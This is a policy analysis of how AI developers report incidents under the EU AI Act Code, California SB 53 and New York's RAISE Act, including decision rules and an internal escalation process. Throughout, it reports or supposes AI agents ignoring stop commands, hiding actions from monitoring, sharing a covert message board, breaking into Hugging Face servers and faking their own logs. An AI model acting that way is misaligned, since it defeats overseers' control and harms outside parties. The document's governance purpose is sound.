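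Reports can differ in how confidently they state the cause, because each regime requires a report at a different level of certainty. The developer could honestly write "we suspect" to the AI Office, "we have reason to believe" to New York and nothing yet to California. But every report should give the same explanation. If engineers think a faulty software update by the hospital is as likely a cause as the agent, each report should mention both possibilities.

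A difference in severity labels is often the easiest to defend. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face breach, and that Cal OES said the breach fell below California's threshold. The two positions do not contradict each other, because each applies a different legal test. A difference between the California and New York labels needs a better explanation, since the two states' definitions have the same wording. For example, the model might have no connection to New York, or the New York office might have issued a rule that changes the result.

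"Discovery" could mean Monday's alert, Tuesday's review of the logs or Thursday's committee decision. The developer should describe each event separately, such as "engineers read the logs at 14:00 on 5 January", and take the times in every report from a single incident record. Each authority can then apply its own rule for when the deadline starts. If the developer gives only a "date of discovery" and it differs between reports, officials could reasonably suspect that the developer chose whichever date made each report appear on time.

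### False statements and admissions

Both states prohibit a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A *large* developer also may not make one about whether it follows its published frontier AI framework, the document that describes how it handles catastrophic risks. McGuireWoods notes that California's fines also apply to false and misleading statements.

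The ban does not cover every mistake in an incident report. Giving the wrong date for the death in Lyon is probably not a statement about catastrophic risk. A false claim that the agent never evaded human control is more likely to be covered, because evading control is one of the dangers listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. The ban more clearly covers a large developer's false claim that it followed its own incident procedure. New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) requires the framework to describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so in New York the claim concerns the developer's compliance with its framework.

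California and New York both exempt a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest early error is protected only if it was also reasonable. Suppose the developer reports on Wednesday that it has cut off the agent's access to the hospital, then finds on Thursday a connection it had missed. The first statement should be protected if engineers had checked the network carefully. If an executive had just assumed that somebody had cut the connection, the statement was made in good faith but was perhaps not reasonable.

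The exception gives developers a reason to correct their reports, even though neither state's reporting section requires an amendment. The Wednesday statement may remain protected because the developer believed it at the time. But a developer that repeats the statement after Thursday, in a press release or a report to another state, no longer has a good-faith defense. Sending a correction to everyone who received the first version is the simplest way to avoid this.

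Under Article 101 of the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission can fine a provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. In October 2026, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If these were formal requests under the Act, a misleading answer could lead to a fine even if the company had no duty to report the original incident.

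Under the Code's recitals, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and the Commission takes the same position. act legal compares this with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, under which notifying a data breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but cautions that the principle is untested for AI incidents. The AI Office should not treat a filing as proof of a violation, but the Code does not require the office to ignore the facts in the report. If those facts show that the developer disregarded its own safeguards, the report could lead to an investigation.

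Neither state's reporting section contains a similar assurance, and both states ask the developer to explain why the incident qualifies. If a court ordered the disclosure of a state report, a lawyer for the patient's family could quote "loss of control" from it. The developer can write that it is reporting on the information now available and has not reached a final conclusion about the cause. It should not understate the facts to protect itself in court, because a report that leaves out the ignored stop commands could be misleading.

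### Other documents about the same incident

A large frontier developer's regular summaries of internal-use risk can also contradict its incident reports. Suppose the October summary describes the developer's monitoring as reliable, and in November the developer reports that a model hid its actions from that monitoring for a week. The October statement may have been reasonable at the time. If January's summary repeats it without mentioning the incident, the developer will struggle to claim good faith.

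The two states may receive their summaries on different schedules, so a developer would benefit from proposing the same dates to both and sending them the same text. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page directs companies to one confidential portal for both summaries and incident reports, which may make it easier for officials to notice discrepancies.

New York's confidentiality rule for these summaries appears to contain a drafting error. The public-records exemption covers reports of internal-use assessments made under section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. California puts its version of the duty in its transparency section, the counterpart of New York's section 1421, so New York's drafters probably copied the cross-reference without updating it. A court would probably correct the mistake, since the act also requires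 a confidential channel for the summaries and limits access to authorized staff. Until the legislature fixes it, a developer has some reason to leave out sensitive technical details the summary does not need.

In the EU, a signatory of the Code justifies its view that a model's systemic risks are acceptable in a document called the Model Report. If an incident or near miss materially undermines that justification, the signatory must update the report and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming the update. The AI Office can therefore learn of a near miss even though it needs no incident report. A developer that describes an incident to California as evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk should expect questions if it leaves its Model Report unchanged.

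The same event may also require disclosures under data-protection and securities law. If the agent in Lyon exposed patients' records, the GDPR generally requires the organization responsible for the data, probably the hospital, to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. A developer that handled the data on the hospital's behalf would have to notify the hospital without undue delay. A company listed in the United States must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. An incident can be serious under the AI Act but immaterial to a very large company's shareholders, so the reports may classify it differently, but the facts in them should be consistent, particularly since every other recipient can read the public securities filing.

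### Reports by employees and the public

A developer's account may not be the first that an authority receives. Members of the public can also report through the state channels, though the two offices must review developers' reports and can choose whether to review the public's. In the EU, the hospital in Lyon could send the AI Office its own version of events, with logs, while the developer is still reading its copy.

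California law protects employees who report that their company failed to file an incident report or made a prohibited false statement. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this protection covers any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The employee can report to a government agency, a law enforcement agency or a manager with authority over the problem.

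When an employee fears a catastrophe but does not suspect a violation, SB 53 protects them only if they are a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Covered employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain colleagues and managers. Cal OES, which receives the company's incident reports, is not on that list, although its portal accepts reports from anyone. An engineer with this kind of concern would therefore be safer reporting to the Attorney General than to Cal OES.

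LawAI finds other gaps in SB 53. Its whistleblower protections do not cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models, whereas New York's general whistleblower law is broader. California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a large frontier developer, though an employee can also sue for damages. In the EU, the experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for a dedicated whistleblower channel at the AI Office, and the Commission opened one in November 2025.

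Large developers in California must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who raises a concern through it, and inform the board every quarter. LawAI observes that a company has an incentive to tell its staff when it has reported an incident, because an employee who doesn't know may report the company for failing to do so. The company could go further and share the text of the report with the engineers who investigated the incident, since they are the most likely to notice if it differs from the logs.

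## The costs of reporting too much and too little

A developer that must report to several authorities on different deadlines could simplify its work by reporting every suspected incident to all of them within 24 hours. The argument for this policy has three premises. A report that meets the shortest deadline also meets the longer ones. A needless report does the developer little harm, while a missed one can bring a large fine. Officials can sort the reports they receive, so extra reports do them little harm.

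Under this policy, the developer in the Lyon example would have written to the AI Office, Cal OES and the New York office on Monday, before any evidence linked its model to the incident. A developer that applied the policy to every customer would report deaths and network failures at any hospital that used its model, and most of them would have nothing to do with AI. No rule requires this overreporting, and the recipients would learn little from it.

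### Whether the shortest deadline satisfies the others

None of the three regimes penalizes a developer for reporting early, but the developer still has to write to each authority separately.

In the EU, filing early also creates more work later, because the Code requires regular updates and a final report. If the model turns out to have had no part in the incident, the developer will have to explain that to the AI Office before it can close the file. A developer that files many precautionary reports could have to do this for each one.

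Industry has a different objection to short deadlines. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that setting deadlines on the assumption that the company has already found the root cause leads to premature and unreliable reports. The current rules mostly avoid this problem, since none of them requires a root cause in the initial report. But the objection applies to a policy of reporting at the first alert, because California and New York ask why an incident qualifies, and on Monday the Lyon developer could only have guessed.

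### What a needless report costs

Arnold and Llerena describe the states' requirement as basic and low-cost, and the report is quick to write. Most of the burden comes after filing. Officials may ask questions or open an investigation, and a plaintiff may obtain the report in court. The developer must also keep each report consistent with all its other statements.

Companies seem to worry about these later costs. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm that counts GDPR data-breach notices every year, guessed that the number had leveled off because companies were growing wary of the investigations, fines and compensation claims that can follow a notice. But notices rose by 22% the next year, so wariness can't have held companies back much.

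Writing a report can also take people away from stopping the incident. For such cases, Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law require only a simple notice, with a fuller report once the danger has passed. A developer can do much the same under the current rules by sending a short initial report, but doing so for every alert will often interrupt its engineers unnecessarily.

### Whether authorities can sort what they receive

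The GDPR's 72-hour rule covers every personal-data breach unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) counted an average of 443 notices a day to European data protection authorities in the year to January 2026, or about 160,000 in total, up from 363 a day the year before. The firm says the authorities are "inundated" and want to concentrate on the serious cases. It does not estimate how many notices were needless, and it suggests that a rise in cyberattacks and new reporting laws may explain part of the increase.

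In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring notice only of breaches likely to pose a *high* risk, and allowing 96 hours instead of 72. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, supported both changes. Its *Digital Omnibus* says they would reduce the burden on organizations without affecting the protection of personal data. Regulators rarely support receiving fewer reports, so this is good evidence that many low-risk notices were of little use to them. On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position that also allows 96 hours, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). The change is not yet law. Talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members have agreed on their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but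 raise privacy concerns* (2026).

An example from American aviation is more troubling because the reports contained a clear warning. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes but did not analyze the data sufficiently or act in time. The data came from a voluntary safety reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", the board's chair told FlightGlobal.

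The volume of data does not excuse the FAA. Michigan Public (2025) reports 15,214 close encounters between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of them, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. That is about two a month, so a simple filter by distance would have produced a list that one analyst could read. But the FAA reviewed such events case by case and missed the pattern, according to Gizmodo's *FAA Could Have Prevented Fatal D.C. Plane Collision, Investigation Finds*. Authorities can sort reports if somebody has that job and the reports record the facts that separate serious events from trivial ones, but neither condition is certain to hold at a new AI office.

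The AI offices will receive reports from far fewer companies than data protection authorities do. Still, if five developers each sent the New York office one precautionary report a day, it would receive more than 1,800 a year. Its staff might also start reading the most cautious developers' reports less carefully, including the few important ones.

### A rule for deciding when to report

Needless reports have a cost, so a developer needs a way to weigh it against the cost of failing to report a real incident. Let p be the probability that an event is reportable, C_false the cost of a needless report, and C_missed the extra cost of failing to send a required one.

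If the developer reports, it wastes C_false whenever the event does not qualify, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it does not report, its expected cost is p × C_missed. Reporting is therefore cheaper when:

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_missed

Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false < p × (C_false + C_missed), and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

**Report when p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)**

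Suppose a needless report costs $50,000 in staff time, legal advice and follow-up questions, and a missed one costs $950,000 on average in fines, legal fees and lost trust. The threshold is 50,000 / (50,000 + 950,000), or 5%. The developer should report an event with a 10% chance of qualifying, but not one with a 1% chance. If a needless report cost nothing, the threshold would be zero and any chance of qualifying would justify a report, which is the argument for reporting everything.

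A needless EU report takes more work than a needless state report because of the updates, but the maximum EU fine is far higher, so the threshold for reporting may well be lower in the EU. A developer that considers only its own interests will also get the threshold wrong from society's point of view. It ignores the officials' wasted time, which would raise the threshold, and the harm to people whom a report could have protected, which would lower it. If the same fault could kill patients in other hospitals, that harm far outweighs the officials' wasted time.

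### When a legal duty overrides the rule

The rule identifies the cheapest choice, which may be illegal. New York's reasonable-belief trigger applies regardless of what a report would cost. Suppose a company puts the cost of a needless report at $3 million because it fears that any report will set off lawsuits, and the cost of a missed one at only $2 million because it thinks nobody will find out. Its threshold for reporting is 60%. If it estimates from its logs a 55% chance that an agent injured someone while out of control, it would not report under the rule, but it very likely has a legal duty to do so.

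A company must report when the law requires it, even if p is below the company's threshold. It may also report voluntarily when p is above the threshold.

A company also cannot avoid the duty to report by assigning a low probability to an incident despite strong evidence, since the test is what the facts would lead a reasonable developer to believe. Including doubts about the law in p is particularly risky. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an agent ignored its stop commands, and a 50% chance that a court would call this a loss of control. Multiplying the two gives a p of 40%. But if the court adopts that reading, it will probably judge the company by the 80% figure, because courts rarely accept a misreading of a statute as an excuse.

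The Code's reasonable-likelihood test limits its signatories similarly. The rule can apply more widely in California, which has no such test.

### Screening a thousand alerts

Developers have to find the reportable incidents among many alerts that turn out to be harmless. Suppose a developer's monitoring produces 1,000 alerts in a year and five of them are reportable incidents. Its screening process flags 90% of reportable incidents and wrongly flags 2% of the other alerts.

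On average, the screen flags 4.5 of the five real incidents and 2% of the other 995 alerts, which is 19.9. If every flagged alert were reported, only about 18% of the reports (4.5 of 24.4) would concern real incidents. The screen misjudges few alerts, but harmless alerts are so much more common than real incidents that the 2% flagged by mistake outnumber all the real ones.

The developer could add a second review, in which specialists examine only the flagged alerts. Suppose they confirm 90% of the real incidents that reach them and wrongly confirm 10% of the other alerts. The table compares four policies, using the same costs as before ($50,000 for a needless report and $950,000 for a missed one).

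| Policy | Reports sent | Share that are real | Real incidents missed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report every alert | 1,000 | 0.5% | 0 | $49.8 million |
| Report every flagged alert | 24.4 | 18% | 0.5 | $1.5 million |
| Report only after a second review | 6.0 | 67% | 0.95 | $1.0 million, plus the cost of the review |
| Report nothing | 0 | – | 5 | $4.8 million |

On these figures, reporting every alert costs about ten times as much as reporting nothing. Reporting every alert would be cheaper than reporting only the flagged ones if a needless report cost less than about $490. That might pay for an hour of a lawyer's time, but not for answering any follow-up questions.

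The second review saves money if it costs less than about $19,000 per flagged alert, but it nearly doubles the number of missed incidents. It also takes time, and New York's 72-hour reporting period may already have started. An 18% chance would probably not support a reasonable belief by itself, but that figure is an average over all flagged alerts. A particular alert may come with logs that leave little doubt, and the developer should then report it without waiting for the specialists.

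### Evidence that organizations report too little

It may be optimistic to assume that a screen catches 90% of real incidents. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), estimated that hospitals' internal systems recorded only 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered. For a later study, the inspector general examined the cases of 770 patients who left the hospital in October 2018 and found 299 harm events. Hospitals answered questions about 266 of these events. They had not recorded 49% of them, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%.

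Narrow definitions were often the reason hospitals failed to record patient harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that in many cases staff did not consider the event harm, or said that recording it was not standard practice. AI developers could make the same mistake if they taught their engineers only the legal definitions. An engineer who thinks only deaths count may never pass on a log of an agent ignoring commands.

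Even the events that hospitals recorded seldom reached the authorities. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examined 94 recorded events. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them, but they reported only five. They also voluntarily reported seven of the other 79. The sample is small, but it shows that a legal duty to report does not ensure that hospitals do so.

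In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) draw lessons from nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and health care. They warn against thresholds so low that reports swamp the system, but their examples of vague or incomplete rules are just as worrying. Some states did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, and companies relied on this exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Carmakers avoided handing over documents about safety defects by denying that the problems concerned safety, and one later recalled vehicles for those same problems.

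Mandatory reporting can also make companies behave better. Wei and Heim cite a finding that complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general, possibly because the duty deterred unsafe practices. A report can therefore have value even if the official who receives it learns nothing new, a benefit that developers leave out when they calculate their own costs. However, Wei and Heim did not attempt a full cost-benefit analysis and mostly set aside security incidents such as stolen model weights.

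### GovAI's case for wider reporting

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the nonprofit research group GovAI, argues that the current AI rules miss too much. GovAI points to that summer's incidents, which the public learned about from outside researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already required reporting.

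This evidence counts more against California than against the EU. Incident reports are confidential, so the public would not learn of an incident from them even if every developer filed on time. OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face breach, whereas Cal OES considered a report unnecessary. GovAI mainly criticizes the EU for not requiring an independent investigation after an incident or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

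GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Adding internal use would matter most in the EU, since the state definitions already include it. In California and New York, adding near misses would make more difference than adding internal use, because most of the state tests require harm. Both extensions would need an exception for safety research like the one in the states' deception test.

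The brief's other proposals concern what happens after a report. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix failures and show that they had carried out those plans. Independent investigators would examine the most serious incidents and near misses. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which would have helped Hugging Face in July. These measures would make each report more useful without increasing the number of reports, so they wouldn't worsen overreporting.

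### How many near misses there might be

Wei and Heim cite an estimate from health care that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. In one hospital study they describe, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. At 300 to one, five serious AI incidents a year would come with as many as 1,500 near misses. European data protection authorities receive that many notices in four days, so a few specialized offices might be able to handle the reports. But AI agents take so many actions that the ratio could be far higher unless the law defined a near miss narrowly.

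The Frontier Model Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary channels. It argues that broad mandates produce so many reports that important ones are hard to find, and that they discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Its members have an interest in this conclusion because they would have to comply with wider mandates. The forum also published its brief two months before the Hugging Face breach. Still, the GDPR figures lend some support to its point about volume.

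Arnold and Llerena reply that a requirement this light can reasonably cover more events, and that lawmakers should save narrow definitions for more onerous disclosures. They also object that the state tests require a developer to know too much before it reports. To decide whether a model's deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, a developer may have to complete the investigation that a report is supposed to start. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports in which companies can combine and anonymize less urgent events.

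Lawmakers could combine these positions by requiring prompt reports of a few kinds of grave near miss, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems, and periodic summaries of the rest. The prompt-reporting requirement would have covered the Hugging Face breach without making a developer report every failed attempt to leave a sandbox.

### Voluntary channels

Broad reporting creates less work and delay when it is voluntary and separate from the mandatory system. The sender can describe an event without arguing that it meets a legal definition, and a large number of minor reports does not delay the officials who handle serious ones. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends running mandatory, voluntary and public reporting side by side. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would make reports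 mandatory for events such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, and voluntary for near misses and operational failures.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have a voluntary channel. In March 2025, they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the forum credits the agreement with concrete safety improvements at member companies. But members share this information with one another, and the forum is still exploring how to include governments. The channel seems to have limited reach even among members. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong, yet Anthropic didn't search for similar hacks until OpenAI's public announcement prompted it to.

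The best-known voluntary system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports from pilots, controllers and others since 1975. The FAA regulates aviation, but NASA runs the system, removes identifying details and passes on what it learns. With some exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim attribute part of the system's success to this separation, because people are more willing to report a mistake to an agency that cannot fine them.

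The same design failed on the railroads. NASA also runs a confidential system for reporting close calls on trains, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. AI may be more like rail than aviation. Wei and Heim note that AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and that AI has almost no labor unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programs.

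### Safe harbors for developers that report

GovAI proposes trying out safe harbors, which protect a company from some of the legal consequences of what it reports, to encourage early and candid reports. An earlier paper from the think tank IAPS, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, also recommended shielding developers from liability arising from their reports. For a voluntary version of its scheme, the paper suggested that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages as long as they participate in good faith.

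Fear of liability discourages people from reporting. In a survey of health care providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected their reports from disclosure in court. The effect on companies could be more harmful, since Wei and Heim also describe firms that deliberately keep fewer records for fear of litigation. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that New York's RAISE Act gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting, and recommends making reports less burdensome to file.

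In the decision rule, a safe harbor lowers C_false, and so lowers the threshold at which a developer will report. If it is too generous, it can also lower C_missed, because a company that could escape punishment by confessing later would have less reason to report on time. Aviation rules limit this danger with a deadline and exclusions. According to TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines*, the FAA waives fines for inadvertent violations reported within ten days, but not for crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders.

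Removing names would protect AI developers much less than it protects pilots, because there are so few developers. A safe harbor for developers would therefore have to restrict what authorities may do with the report, for example by barring the Attorney General from using it as evidence for a fine, but not from acting on other evidence. Neither California nor New York has such a rule now, and the office that receives reports in each state can pass them to that state's Attorney General.

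## Building one internal escalation process

Developers that report incidents don't yet have a safe harbor, and reporting every alert would be wasteful. A developer therefore needs an internal process that finds the reportable incidents quickly. Under all three regimes, engineers have to establish what happened, save the evidence and record when they learned each fact, so only the legal tests and the reports need to differ.

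This process has ten steps and relies on two roles. The duty officer, a role staffed in shifts day and night, hears about every suspected incident. The filer decides whether to report and can file without anyone else's agreement. None of the three regimes requires these roles or the internal time limits below, which run from the first credible sign of an incident.

| Step | Who | Internal time limit |
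|---|---|---|
| 1. Pass on the alert | Anyone who notices a problem | One hour |
| 2. Save the logs | Duty officer | At once |
| 3. Check for danger to life | Duty officer | One hour, then again after every important new fact |
| 4. Apply the EU and state tests separately | A lawyer and an engineer | 24 hours |
| 5. Note the time of each trigger | Duty officer, then the filer | As it happens |
| 6. Keep one incident record | Everyone on the case | From the first alert |
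| 7. Decide whether to report | Filer | 24 hours |
| 8. Send a short initial report | Filer | Before the earliest legal deadline |
| 9. Send updates | Filer | At least every four weeks while the incident is open |
| 10. Write down the reason for not reporting | Filer | 24 hours |

### Getting every alert to one person

A developer may learn of an incident from its own monitoring, an employee, a customer or an outside researcher, and all of these reports should go to the duty officer. This helps signatories keep their commitment under the Code to look for incidents outside the company and tell others how to report them. It also helps developers meet New York's 72-hour deadline, because the 72 hours can start when an ordinary employee learns the facts, even if the lawyers hear about them much later.

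Intake failed at OpenAI in 2026, when one team's discovery of the agents' message board did not reach the leaders handling the 5 July security incident. Automated monitoring can fail as well. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests because of the volume of data (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Employees should therefore be able to reach the duty officer directly, even when the monitoring system has flagged nothing.

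Staff also need to know what to pass on. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the federal standards institute (NIST) and two security agencies (NSA and CISA), is a useful starting point. ("Super intelligence" is the government's current term for AI.) The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition doesn't require anyone to be hurt, so it covers many events that the legal tests leave out.

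But the definition is too narrow to be the only intake rule. It excludes theft of model weights by a human intruder and actions that an attacker directs, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The guidance covers actions that affect no outside party, but a press release from NSA (2026) describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", which might lead a reader to ignore an agent that falsifies logs inside the company. A better rule is for staff to report any unauthorized access to weights, any agent acting outside its instructions, and any sign that a model contributed to harm.

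### Saving the logs before anyone knows the cause

As soon as the duty officer opens a case, the company should stop deleting the relevant prompts, outputs, agent commands, access logs and staff messages. According to the Code's recitals, the information that explains an incident may already be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer notices the incident. Signatories must keep what they gather about an incident for at least five years.

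The company cannot save logs at that point if it has already deleted them. OpenAI's agents used the German wiki for two months, so a company that kept logs for only 30 days would have lost the logs from the start of such an incident. The normal retention period has to be long enough to cover incidents that nobody has noticed yet. The company should also keep copies where the agent cannot alter them, since agents faked parts of their own logs in the Hugging Face case.

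To stop agents from leaving material for one another, federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning machines that the developer discards after one task. Discarding a machine can also destroy evidence of an incident, so the developer must copy the logs to another system while the task is still running.

In the Lyon case, some of the evidence belongs to the hospital and the company that built the hospital's agent. The developer can ask for that evidence after the death, but either may refuse if it expects a lawsuit. The developer would be in a stronger position if its contracts already required customers to save and share logs after a serious failure.

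### Checking for danger to life

The duty officer should next ask whether anyone could die or suffer serious injury if the company did nothing for the next day. If so, the officer should stop the agent, if possible, and call someone who can protect the people at risk. This step helps meet the 24-hour reporting rule in California and New York, but the officer should act without first checking whether that rule applies, because a warning is most useful before anyone is hurt.

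The check will fail if the duty officer has to ask permission to stop an agent. The federal guidance calls for mechanisms to terminate agents quickly, and Johnson reports that it also calls for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Executives should not have to approve an emergency stop, but they are well placed to decide on a restart, which can wait until they understand the risks. A restart deserves more scrutiny than a stop. OpenAI let its evaluations resume after the incident of 5 July, and by 11 July agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers.

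A more ordinary failure is not knowing whom to call. A duty officer in San Francisco may need working phone numbers for a hospital in Lyon and the French emergency services at three in the morning. The developer should collect these contacts when a customer starts using its models in hospitals, power grids or other places where a failure could kill people.

### One deadline, two severity tests

The company can use one internal deadline for every regime because a decision made in time for one deadline is also in time for any longer one. If the filer decides within 24 hours, one day remains before the Code's shortest deadline and two days before New York's. The danger check has its own one-hour limit because the imminent-risk report could otherwise be late.

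Severity tests can't be combined in this way, because each covers incidents that the other does not. If a company reported whatever met either test, it would send a harmless theft of weights to Cal OES and harmless deception to the AI Office, although neither report is required. If it reported only what met both, it would miss mandatory reports under all three regimes.

A severity score also can't determine which incidents must be reported. The federal guidance recommends scoring incidents and near misses, though it leaves a scale of "Incident Severity Scores" to future work. A score can help the duty officer decide whom to alert. But the theft of a whole frontier model would rank near the top of any sensible scale and a bruised arm near the bottom, yet California and New York require a report of the bruise if an AI agent beyond anyone's control caused it, and don't require one for the theft.

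The lawyer and the engineer should therefore fill in two forms. The first covers the harms in Article 3(49) and the Code's cybersecurity category. The second covers the four state tests, which California and New York share, and whether the model has a connection to New York. Engineers may need a working definition of "loss of control" for the second form. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers to adapt, describes loss-of-control risks as those from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording fits the broader reading of the control test and is easy to apply quickly, although METR was describing a category of risk, not interpreting the state laws.

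Each question on the form needs "not yet known" as a possible answer. Otherwise, an engineer who has heard of no injury may tick "no", and nobody will check again. For "not yet known" answers, the form can include fields for the missing fact and the person who will find it out.

### Trigger times and the incident record

All the deadlines depend on what the company knew and when, so the record needs a separate entry for each of these moments:

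- the first alert
- the first evidence that the company's model was involved
- the first facts that could support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident had occurred
- knowledge of all the facts that make the event reportable
- the discovery of any imminent danger
- the formal determination, if there is one

Two or more of these may occur in the same minute. Each entry should name the employee who learned the fact, describe the evidence they had, and give the time in a single time zone. The most likely mistake is to record when the legal team found out but omit that an engineer had read the logs the day before. Entries written at the time are also more convincing than entries written a week later.

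So that every report draws on the same facts, the incident record should include the trigger times, the facts and their sources, the location of the saved logs, both severity forms, and each decision with the name of the person who made it. It should also include a copy of everything the company has told outsiders about the incident, including press statements.

The Code requires signatories to document serious incidents but does not require them to keep the records in one file. It also lets them wait until the AI Office asks before compiling some records of key decisions. Waiting would work poorly for incidents, because a company would struggle to assemble a reliable account from scattered chat messages in two days.

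A record can fail because people are afraid to write in it. A court may order the company to produce it, so lawyers may tell engineers to put as little as possible in writing. The company can reduce this problem by keeping legal advice in a separate document, where it is more likely to stay confidential, and limiting the record to facts, test results and decisions. Corrections should be new entries with their own timestamps, because changing an old entry would destroy the evidence of what the company believed when it filed.

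### A person who can file without consensus

The filer's authority matters most in New York, where the 72-hour clock may run while executives are still arguing about what happened. That authority also helps a provider report "without undue delay" in the EU. The Code, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), commits signatories to "clearly define, assign and document" responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company. Appointing the filer in writing would fit that commitment.

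Colleagues can correct the filer's facts but should not be able to veto a report. An executive who disagrees can record the objection in the incident record, and the report still goes out on time. A cautious filer may file too much. The company can reduce this risk by giving the filer the decision rule for doubtful cases and a reminder that a legal duty overrides the rule. A filer who answers to the head of product may file too little, so it is safer for the filer to answer to the general counsel or the board.

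This arrangement often fails for mundane reasons, such as when the filer is on a plane, the deputy has no password for the Cal OES portal, or nobody has registered the company with the New York office. At least two deputies should have the filer's authority and access. The federal guidance recommends drills that include reporting, and a company would learn the most from one held on a holiday weekend.

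The filer also needs an up-to-date list of recipients. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic's disclosure of incidents involving government systems led to a White House reporting mandate in October 2026. That mandate would have made a list drawn up in September out of date.

### Initial reports and updates

An initial report should cover what the company knows, what it does not yet know and what it has done. The filer completes the Code's seven parts for the EU, marking any gaps, and the four short items for the states. A few paragraphs are usually enough, and the Code requires only detail "appropriate for the severity of the incident".

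Companies are most often tempted to explain too much. A guess about the cause may be wrong by the next day, and the company will then have to correct it everywhere it appears. Copying the EU report into a state form can also cause problems, because a phrase such as "serious incident" has no legal meaning in California. It is better to copy the facts and write the legal reasons separately.

Only the EU requires updates, but each update is a good time to review the state reports too. Before sending one to the AI Office, the filer should repeat both severity tests and check whether anything sent to Cal OES or the New York office is now wrong. Otherwise, if investigators learn something important in the fifth week, when the lawyers have moved on to other work, the state reports may go uncorrected. A signatory may also have to reassess its whole safety framework if an incident suggests that the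 risks from one of its models are no longer acceptable.

### Writing down why there was no report

If the filer decides not to report, the record should contain the facts, the result of each test and the reason for the decision. No regime expressly requires such a note, but it helps a signatory meet the Code's requirement to keep track of key decisions about systemic risk. It is also the company's best evidence of good judgment if an official later asks why it did not report.

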